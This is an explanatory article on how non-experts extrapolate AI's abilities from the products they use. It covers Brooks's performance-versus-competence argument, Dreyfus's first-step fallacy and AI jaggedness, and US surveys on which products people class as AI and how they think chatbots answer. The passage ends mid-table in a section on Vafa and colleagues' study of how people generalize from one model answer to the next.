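# How non-experts judge what AI can do from the products they see

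## What it means to judge AI from one product

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) from a handful of products, such as a chatbot on a phone, a driver-assistance feature in a car, the automated assistant on a bank's website and an occasional staged demonstration. They use these products to judge what AI in general can do, how quickly it is improving and how dangerous it may become. They act on these judgments when they hand a task to a machine, look away from the road or tell a pollster whether the government should regulate AI. Most experiments on how people form these judgments are recent, but the debate over whether the products justify them goes back to the 1960s.

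Extrapolation means inferring what AI can do in general, or will soon do, from seeing what one product did. It has three steps. One is from a task to other tasks. For example, someone who sees a chatbot write a good cover letter may conclude that it can probably check a tenancy agreement. Another is from one system to others, as when someone sees a chatbot invent a court case and concludes that AI invents court cases. The third is from present ability to future ability and risk. Someone may reason that because AI cannot book a train ticket today, nobody needs to worry about it in ten years. People often take all three steps at once, but each rests on its own assumption and can be wrong even if the others are right.

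People who judge AI from one product can easily overlook that they are generalizing from one system to others, because "AI" refers to both the product and the technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, the trained program at the core, from a system, which is what the user gets. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. One company may also build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, so a customer arguing about a refund is using the model as a retailer has set it up. Developers run some systems only inside their own companies, where customers never see them. Judging AI's risks from one product requires a further assumption, because danger depends on who can use a system and what safeguards it has, as well as on what it can do.

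### Why the inference works for people

Someone who can translate a legal contract can usually also write a letter in either language, explain a clause, notice that a date is missing and admit when a passage is beyond them. These abilities tend to come together in people, so one sample of a person's work is good evidence of their other abilities. Employers rely on this when they set a test.

People who see an AI program do one task tend to assume it has the other abilities of a person who can do that task. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, a 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes this habit. If a person tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. People who heard that a program had produced the same caption credited it with everything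 a human captioner would know. But the image-labelling programs of the time could only produce captions, so Brooks concluded that "human-style generalizations do not apply." He called what the program did its *performance*, and the wider ability we expect of a person who does the same thing *competence*.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) pointed out that chess programs running on laptops outranked every human player but could not explain to a pupil why one move was better than another.

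These examples are dated. A current chatbot that accepts images will answer the Frisbee questions, and Brooks's description of the AI of 2017 as "incredibly narrow" does not fit systems that write code, translate and discuss contracts. The argument still holds as a warning that success at one task is weaker evidence of ability at a related task for a machine than for a person. Because current systems can do so many things, judging them as one would judge a person now gives the right answer much of the time, which arguably makes the error harder to catch.

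Brooks also covered only one direction of error. Cognitive scientists have long used "performance" and "competence" a little differently, and in their usage either can occur without the other. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and a well-prepared student who panics can be competent but perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers constantly apply the first lesson to language models, that good performance doesn't prove competence, but hardly ever apply the second, that poor performance doesn't rule it out.

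Hu and Frank tested whether models can tell the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better, and they also compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The models often did better on the probability comparison, so some of their failures came from the form of the question. In another case, humans had beaten models at following deeply nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better. A person who tries a chatbot once, with a vague question, is running a much cruder test than either of these. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two opposite errors: anthropomorphism, which is reading human-like traits into a model's output too easily, and anthropodenial,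 the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for dismissing an ability because it does not look like ours.

### The first-step fallacy

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 RAND Corporation paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is a classic critique of predicting AI's future from its present abilities. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus found that the chess program Simon had helped to write lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. Machine translation had also progressed quickly at first and then slowed. Many researchers had felt that a working system was close, and five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's explanation that the solved problems "were indeed many but just the simplest ones".

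Researchers solve the easy problems first, so the early rate of success overstates the later one, and people can't tell from early results how hard the remaining problems are. When two AI researchers defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

The first-step fallacy is the claim that AI research has been moving along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". The computer scientist Mitchell (2021) quotes this later definition by Dreyfus in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* and credits the name to Bar-Hillel. She adds that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume that general AI is that much closer.

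The argument shows that an early success is poor evidence that AI is close to its goal. It does not show that the approach will fail, though Dreyfus went on to claim something close to that. He held that in two of four kinds of intelligent activity, significant progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". One early reply was Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an MIT memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Both sides turned out to be partly wrong. A digital computer did beat the world chess champion, but in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, and fluent machine translation is now in everyday use. Mitchell's examples of the fallacy include the description of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence", yet the general-purpose systems of 2026 descend from that line of models. People mostly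 learn afterwards whether an early success was a step toward the goal. Someone who sees a chatbot make a mistake and decides that AI has stopped advancing is drawing a similarly weak conclusion in the opposite direction.

### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is the tendency of AI systems to fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard. In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) recall a standard example from ChatGPT's early years, when it passed an MBA course in operations management at the Wharton business school but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models take in text in chunks that often span several letters, which makes spelling less natural for them than for people. An observer who assumed that what is hard for people is hard for AI would have overestimated ChatGPT's spelling after seeing only the exam, or underestimated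 its exam performance after seeing only the spelling.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) treats users' difficulty in learning where an AI's weak spots are as a problem of information. In his model, all tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. The expected squared error is zero at these points and largest midway between neighboring ones, where it equals a quarter of the distance between them. Users see the AI's overall quality but not where the points are.

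Gans illustrates how averages can mislead with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, users meet the long gaps in an AI's abilities more often than a count of the gaps suggests. Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. The model is theoretical and assumes that points are scattered at random, whereas real developers patch the failures that users complain about. Still, it gives a reason why a product can improve a great deal and continue to surprise people.

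More recent models show the same pattern. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models from late 2025 for a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of valid code, with a board and draggable pieces, but the chess positions were most often impossible. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable but would have checked the puzzles. The researchers expect newer models to fix this fault. They also claim more broadly that people's intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". A few failures are weaker evidence for that claim than experiments on people's intuitions would be.

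### Too much or too little, by which yardstick?

An extrapolation overshoots when it overestimates what AI can do, and undershoots when it underestimates it. To apply either term, we have to specify which AI we mean. Three choices are reasonable: the product the person saw, the best system at the time, and later systems.

A hypothetical café owner drafts supplier emails with the free chatbot on her phone, likes the results, and concludes that AI can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping unsupervised. If her chatbot actually goes wrong after ten minutes' worth and the best system can manage a full day's worth, she has overestimated her chatbot sixfold and greatly underestimated the best system. The overestimate will cost her money if she hands her accounts to the chatbot, but the underestimate matters more if she is deciding whether her trade needs protection from automation. A survey question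 about whether "AI" can do bookkeeping leaves unclear whether she is answering about her own chatbot or the best system.

The best system is also the hardest to measure. Many tests are outdated, or their questions have leaked into the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use. It adds that results depend so much on the exact prompt that it is hard to prove a system can't do something. Results on the same test can also change with the time allowed. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves) scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes these figures from Stanford's 2025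 AI Index, so they are old, but results still depend on test conditions.

Later systems can overturn a judgement that was sound when someone made it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed mathematics problems that require novel insight and useful housework by robots among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. By the end of the year, AI had solved several famous open mathematics problems. The judgement about housework has held up better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a success rate of 12% on real household tasks. The futurist Roy Amara's adage, which Brooks applied to AI in 2017, holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

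### Who counts as a non-expert, and what the studies can show

A non-expert here is anyone who does not build or evaluate AI models for a living. This includes most lawmakers and officials, as well as doctors, lawyers and programmers who use AI daily and know their own trade well. Knowing a trade well is only of limited help in judging what AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse on balance when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

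Surveys are one of three main tools for studying how non-experts judge AI. Researchers ask a sample of people, ideally a representative one, what they believe. The results can show how common a belief is and which other answers go with it, but not what caused it. If heavy users of chatbots rate AI as more capable, using chatbots may have raised their opinion of AI, or a high opinion may have led them to use chatbots. Surveys also can't show whether people's beliefs are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19%.

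In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different material, such as a chatbot's success or its failure, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be chance comes from the material. But the setup is artificial. Respondents see a short extract that someone else picked and usually answer within minutes, so researchers learn little about how using a product for a year affects people.

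Field experiments also assign people at random, but in a real setting where researchers can watch what people do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. About half of the parents, chosen at random, saw answers that were at least close to the question, and the others saw stranger ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose the chatbot. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly fifteen people and six. The first group was more likely both to choose the chatbot and to use it, but so few people used it that the estimated size of the effect on use is shaky.

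Some of the best-known evidence comes from single events, such as a crash or a hearing. An event can prove that somebody drew a particular conclusion from a product and show what followed, but not how many others would have drawn the same conclusion.

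## What people count as AI and how they think chatbots work

People can draw conclusions about AI from a product only if they think the product is AI, and they don't think of many of the most widely used AI products that way. Someone who follows a navigation app's route or a streaming service's film recommendation is relying on machine learning (programs that pick up patterns from data instead of following rules a person wrote). But if she thinks of the navigation app as a map, its successes won't change her opinion of AI.

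### Which products people class as AI

The most careful evidence on this predates chatbots. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, ran a survey experiment in 2018 on how Americans use the word. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and, as *Appendix A* of the study explains, matched them down to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the US adult population. Respondents saw ten technologies, all of which used AI or machine learning, and ticked those that they thought used a particular thing. For a random quarter of them that thing was "artificial intelligence", and for the others it was "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Zhang and Dafoe deliberately left all four terms undefined. These are the weighted results from *Appendix B*, in percent:

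| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social robots | 64 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Virtual assistants such as Siri | 63 | 67 | 59 | 45 |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56 | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Smart speakers | 55 | 61 | 47 | 36 |
| Drones without a human controller | 53 | 65 | 49 | 58 |
| Industrial robots | 40 | 65 | 37 | 68 |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36 | 44 | 35 | 21 |
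| Google Search | 36 | 52 | 45 | 22 |
| Google Translate | 29 | 45 | 33 | 20 |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28 | 45 | 38 | 18 |

People saw AI in things that talk or move around by themselves. They saw it most often in robots that socialize with humans, which hardly anyone had at home in 2018, and least often in Google Translate and film recommendations.

Answers also depended on whether people were asked about "AI" or "machine learning", which was assigned at random. In the machine-learning group, 45% ticked Google Search, compared with only 36% in the AI group, and the gap for recommendations was about as large. Machine learning is a kind of AI, so anyone who thinks Google Search uses machine learning should also think it uses AI. Some people must have taken "AI" to mean something more advanced than a search engine.

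Some respondents were not paying attention. In the robotics group, nearly a third failed to tick industrial robots, even though the word "robots" is in the name. Zhang and Dafoe report in *Appendix C* that people who hurried through the survey ticked fewer boxes. So 29% probably underestimates how many Americans knew that Google Translate used AI. But inattention can't explain why the same group ticked virtual assistants twice as often as translation.

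Zhang and Dafoe offer two further explanations. One is that many people are unfamiliar with AI; nearly half of Americans in a 2017 poll said they didn't know much about it. The other is the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once it has become commonplace. If the AI effect is real, people judging AI by the products they recognize as AI would leave out the systems that work well enough to become boring and count the new, unreliable ones, which would lead them to underestimate what AI can do. But the 2018 respondents also associated AI with sociable robots, which could lead them to overestimate it. Zhang and Dafoe asked only which products use AI, not what AI can do, so the experiment can't settle which matters more.

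Americans scored higher on a later quiz by Pew Research Center (2023), which asked six questions about AI in everyday life, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. On average people got 3.7 right, and 30% got all six. The question about customized music playlists was answered correctly by 57%, double the 28% who had recognized film and book recommendations as AI in 2018. Some of the increase may be due to learning, but choosing among four answers is also easier than deciding how many of ten boxes to tick.

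### The gap between using AI and noticing it

Gallup and Telescope, an organization that works on responsible technology, measured both use and awareness of AI in the same people (Gallup, 2025). In late 2024, they surveyed 3,975 US adults online from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. They first asked whether people had used any AI-enabled product in the past seven days, then asked about six kinds of product: virtual assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping.

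Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that only 36% of respondents said they had used an AI-enabled product, while 50% said they had not and 14% weren't sure. But 99% had used at least one of the six such products in the survey, and 83% had used at least four. Among those who said they had not used one, half had used five or six. More surprisingly, 35% of everyone who said no had talked to an assistant such as Alexa or Siri that week, although assistants were near the top of the list in 2018.

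The headline figure, that 64% of Americans use AI without realizing it, combines people who were unsure with those who said no. It also depends on Gallup's decision to count every weather app and shopping site as AI-enabled. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and a person could reasonably think a weather forecast doesn't fit that definition. The survey is good evidence that people don't connect these products with AI, but weaker evidence that they are mistaken. The six products in the survey also didn't include chatbots, which most obviously prompt people to judge AI.

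In *How Americans View AI Tools*, Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) found that only six in ten Americans considered chatbots, virtual assistants and conversational humanoid robots examples of AI. They suggest that people may reserve the term "AI" for technology that doesn't exist yet.

### What Americans were using in 2026

By February 2026, chatbots were the type of AI that US adults most often thought of first. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey, asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were named by 29%, robots and science fiction by 8%, and search engines by 3%. Only 2% named virtual assistants, although 35% of adults owned a smart speaker. Fewer than one in two hundred named AI agents, the kind of system that does the most without supervision.

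About half of adults (49%) said they used a chatbot, and roughly a quarter used one every day. In August 2024, 33% had said they had ever used one, though Pew worded that question a little differently. Chatbot use was much more common among adults under 30 (66%) than among those aged 65 and over (23%).

ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot, at 44% of all adults, followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%) and Claude (6%). So when an American generalizes from one chatbot, that chatbot is most likely ChatGPT. We can't tell from the brand which model people used, since free and paid accounts can differ a lot.

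Even more people encounter AI through a search engine. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% didn't know whether they did. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that six months earlier, in August 2025, 65% saw these summaries at least sometimes. Of those who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot.

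Chatbot users mostly look things up too. In the 2026 survey, 86% of them used chatbots to search for information, while 48% used them to make or edit images or videos. Most people's experience of AI is therefore asking a question and getting an answer, often in the same search box that used to give them a list of web pages. They might naturally assume that the machine found the answer somewhere.

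### How people think a chatbot answers

A chatbot's developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers in the model so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. When someone asks a question, the model builds the reply a piece at a time, basing each piece on the question and the reply so far, rather than looking up an answer in a stored list. Many chatbots can also search the web, and the model then uses the pages it found to write its reply.

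In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI tool like ChatGPT is doing when it responds. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalyzed the data, which the pollsters had made public. The sample was weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. These were the answers:

- 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database.
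- 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.
- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

When asked what chatbots do, 86% of people correctly said that they write and answer questions with text. Fewer people (39%) knew that AI learns to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. More people got this question right than the one about how AI answers, so at least 11% of the sample knew that AI learns from text but chose a wrong account of how it answers. Some of them may think the text is stored in the machine to be looked up.

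Many of the 45% of Searchlight's respondents who chose the database may have had no idea how a chatbot works until a pollster offered them four options. Mishra reports no "not sure" answer, and the four shares add up to 100%, so respondents with no opinion probably guessed. Pure guessing would give each option 25%, which is close to the share that got it right. Pew Research Center's *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (2023) reports the results of a May 2023 knowledge quiz that included a similar question. In that quiz, 32% knew how large language models produce answers, 15% chose a wrong answer, and about half did neither. But guessing alone would not have made the database more than twice as popular as the script in Searchlight's poll.

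The database answer is also more reasonable than it looks, because people who have watched ChatGPT search the web and list its sources have seen it look something up. They are wrong about the "exact answer", since the model still writes the text and can misreport a page it has just retrieved.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct this misunderstanding. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% the right answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. The simpler explanation is that a chat window reveals very little about how the chatbot works, though regular users may have started out more confused than others and then learned something.

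### Who knows that chatbots make things up

A "hallucination" is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. In the Searchlight data, 51% of respondents knew this meaning. Another 21% thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. The question tested whether people knew the term, so it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that the other half of the public doesn't know that AI can make things up. Someone may have caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant without knowing that this is called a hallucination.

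*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Only 40% agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might still be wrong.

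It is easy to agree that something "might" be wrong, so the statements that respondents had to reject are better evidence of what they believe. About 68% disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Only 51% disagreed that a well-written prompt will always get the truth, while 18% agreed and 31% took neither side. Most Americans, then, know that chatbots can be wrong, but a large minority is unsure whether careful prompting can prevent it.

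Mishra also notes that non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% to 49%). The three-point gap is within the margin of error for the full sample, and the margins for the two groups are wider.

### What each picture predicts

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database should expect it to fail at any problem nobody has solved before, because the database would have no entry for it. This underestimates AI, since AI solved several open mathematics problems in 2026 and ordinary chatbots write code for new programs. That person should also expect the technology to stop improving once the database contains what people already know, and so see little reason to worry about later systems.

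Thinking of a chatbot as a database also makes her overestimate its reliability. A database can contain mistakes, but it doesn't invent court cases, and it returns nothing when it has no entry. She is therefore likely to expect a chatbot to give no answer when it doesn't know, and to take a detailed answer as a sign that the information exists.

Believing that chatbots follow a script leads people to underestimate them even more, since a scripted machine can only handle questions that its writers foresaw. Many older customer-service bots did work this way, so some of the 21% may be generalizing from an accurate view of the only bot they know. People who believe in the script are also likely to overestimate how much control the company has, because if employees had written every reply, they could find and delete the harmful ones. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI systems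 "can only do what humans tell them to do", which is consistent with this belief, although people could agree for other reasons.

Even the correct answer, that a chatbot is "guessing what words should come next," can mislead people, because it describes how a model produces text but gives little indication of how hard a problem the model can solve. Someone who takes it to mean "just autocomplete" will expect mistakes, unlike someone who thinks the model looks up answers in a database, but will underestimate what it can do about as badly.

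No study appears to have tested these predictions directly. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people different accounts of how a chatbot works, then asking them whether it could solve a new puzzle and whether it would invent a source. A general question about trust would not be enough, because picturing a chatbot as a database raises people's expectations of its accuracy but lowers their expectations of its ability.

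Indirect evidence suggests that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database don't conclude that the answers must be right. If 45% of adults hold this belief and 74% accept that a definitive answer might be wrong, at least 19% must do both, though this minimum is rough because the two figures come from different samples. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people generally trusted information from language models less than online search, which would be surprising if they thought the two did the same thing. Mishra suspects that the database belief leads users to trust chatbots too much. He doesn't report whether the respondents who chose the database were also the ones who didn't know about hallucinations, but the public data could be used to check.

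Two studies examine how people's ideas about chatbots relate to their reliance on them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people think aloud while answering factual questions with ChatGPT, and asked them how they thought it generated its responses. Such interviews can connect people's ideas about a chatbot with what they do next, but can't show that one caused the other. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, a 2025 experiment, varied the messages people received about what language models are and reported "nuanced effects" on reliance. It also summarizes an earlier finding by Kim and colleagues that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. Checking for consistency would be of little use with a database, which returns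 the same entry every time, right or wrong. Contradictory answers from a chatbot do show that something is wrong, but two answers that agree may repeat the same made-up claim.

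## Predicting an AI's next answer from its last one

People can judge a chatbot by watching it answer one question and guessing how it will do on another, without knowing how it works. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 of these guesses in a survey and compared them with what language models got right.

### Beliefs before and after an answer

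A person starts with some idea of how likely an AI model is to answer a question correctly. Vafa and colleagues write this prior belief as b(x | f), where f is the model, x is the question and b is a probability between 0 and 1. The person then sees how the model answered a different question, x′, and arrives at a posterior belief, b(x | x′, f). The human generalization function is the rule that takes people from the answer they saw to the posterior belief. The belief change is the difference between the two beliefs:

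Δ(x | x′, f) = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose someone gives a chatbot a 60% chance of answering a biology question correctly, then sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers her estimate to 45%. Her belief change is −0.15.

These beliefs matter because they influence which questions people give to the model. An ordinary test scores every model on the same fixed list. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by h(x | f), the probability that a person would choose to give that question to that model:

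performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model can score badly on this measure because it can answer few questions correctly, or because people misjudge which questions it can answer and ask it ones it gets wrong.

### How an abler model can score lower

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. Model A can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. Model B can answer every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus but none on single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable. On a fixed exam with 100 questions of each kind, A would score 33% and B 67%.

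When users choose the questions, B can score lower than A even though it can do everything A can and more. For example, A's user tries it out, correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, so A scores 100%. B's user sees it solve a multivariable calculus problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each kind. B gets 200 out of 300 right, or 67%.

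B's user still has twice as many right answers, so whether he is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts c, A's user gains 100 and B's user gains 200 − 100c, so they are level when c is 1. If c is 5, B's user ends up at −300. If he had known where B fails, he would have held back the calculus questions it can't do and gained 200. Gans reaches a similar result in his model of uneven AI, finding that a user who can tell where an AI is reliable may benefit from one that is too risky to use blindly, but that learning this takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways.

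Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models of this kind, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In their proof, a person gives the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real users are unlikely to be that unlucky, so how often the better model does worse depends on how people actually generalize.

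### How the survey worked

The researchers took 16,347 questions from two standard tests of language models. The first, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, chemistry and psychology. The second, BIG-Bench Hard, is a collection of puzzles meant to be difficult for language models. The researchers used 22 of its task types and left out six that they thought people would struggle to understand.

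The respondents were English speakers recruited on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. Each worked through 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, they first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered the other question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the model.

In a pilot, the researchers paired questions at random. For most pairs, people's estimates did not change, presumably because two random questions from 79 tasks usually have little to do with each other. For example, most people would not judge whether a model can do arithmetic from its correct answer about a television sitcom.

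But people often don't change their estimates even when the evidence is relevant. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people each did 30 rounds of tasks with an AI's help, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every round they learned whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating stayed the same in 67.3% of rounds. Some people may not have changed their minds, while others may have changed them too little to bother moving the slider, or grown tired of being asked. Some of the unchanged estimates in the pilot by Vafa and colleagues probably have the same explanations, so they don't prove that people saw no connection between the questions.

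Random pairs would have wasted most of the survey's budget, so the researchers ran it in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the 10% that BERT ranked highest, and the others from the rest of the ranking to find kinds of pairs that BERT had missed. This method, called a bandit approach, became better at finding belief changes as the survey went on.

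The seven stages produced 18,480 examples. A final stage added 492 pairs for testing predictions, each judged by at least eight people, for a total of 18,972. Because the researchers looked for belief changes, the share of changes in the full dataset doesn't show how often people generalize in everyday life.

### How predictable people's guesses are

Vafa and colleagues tested how well several programs could predict when people would change their minds, using the final 492 pairs of questions. Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a program ranks a pair where a person's belief changed above one where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and no program could do better if people generalized at random. A program given only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. BERT, which was given the text of the questions,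 scored 0.81. The conclusions people draw from an answer therefore depend on what the questions are about, in ways that many people share.

The score of 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs, because the researchers took two-thirds of the test pairs from the top 1% of the ranking and the rest from the bottom 1%, and extremes are easier to tell apart. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs changed most people's beliefs, so at least a third of the top-ranked pairs did not.

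GPT-4 scored just 0.64, and Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose some of the information needed to predict people's judgments. But GPT-4 was given only ten examples of those judgments, while BERT was trained on all 18,480.

In some versions of the survey, people explained their answers. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." Another thought the model "has a database of regular and already answered questions" and so expected the question to be easy for it. This mistaken picture, which 45% of Americans also chose in Searchlight's poll, made the respondent more confident in the model.

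### Why wrong answers count for more

People were more likely to change their beliefs after seeing the model give a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers had BERT score 10,000 random pairs twice, once as if the first answer had been right and once as if it had been wrong. The average predicted probability of a belief change was 0.32 after a right answer and 0.46 after a wrong one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained on pairs chosen for their tendency to change beliefs. The survey answers used for training also show a gap between right and wrong answers.

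It can be sensible to react more to an AI's mistakes than to its right answers. A person who gives a chatbot an 80% chance of success learns much more from a failure than from a success. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalyzed, people were much more likely to change their rating when the result was far from what they had expected, which fits this explanation. Even after allowing for that distance, they were slightly less likely to change their rating after a right answer than after a wrong one. This could be because people who already rated the AI near the top of the scale had little room to go higher.

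A strong reaction to one mistake can also make people underestimate AI. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), an article about the survey, the economist Alex Imas says that people who don't understand when a model will fail may see more mistakes, which may discourage them from using it.

### Judging people and judging AI

The article also reports that participants did "quite well" at predicting other people's answers but much worse at predicting language models' answers. The evidence comes from a small side experiment, not from the 19,000 examples. Vafa and colleagues had 15 people answer only two kinds of question, high school chemistry and simple logic puzzles. Other respondents then saw answers from these people and from language models, without knowing which were which, and made predictions for 585 pairs.

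When respondents were confident that a person would get the next question right, the person usually did. Language models were right less often when respondents were equally confident in them. People's accuracy also rose with respondents' confidence, while the relationship was less clear for the models. Respondents didn't know who had answered, so they must have applied the same rule to both, and it predicted people's performance better. The experiment doesn't show whether people would reason differently if they knew, as they did in the main survey, that an answer came from an AI.

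*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, offers a reason for the worse fit. It starts from the idea that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain what a haiku is, for example, can almost certainly recognize one. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given conditions.

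The models also often misjudged whether an example fitted the concept. Their reported failure rate on this task was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so they got roughly 28% of these yes-or-no questions wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can use it, which is surely less true of game theory than of haiku. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

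### When mistakes are expensive

The best-known result of the survey is that larger models did worse when mistakes were costly. To get it, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. They awarded points for confidence when a model was right and for doubt when it was wrong:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's posterior belief, and α is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. The score is the average of this quantity over 500 random pairs, divided by the highest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1.

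Each value of α corresponds to a different level of caution. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs α, using the model pays off only when b is at least α / (1 + α). With α at 1, a person should use it when she is at least 50% confident, and with α at 99, when she is at least 99% confident. These are the scores for four of the models at different levels of required confidence:

| Required confidence | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
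|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
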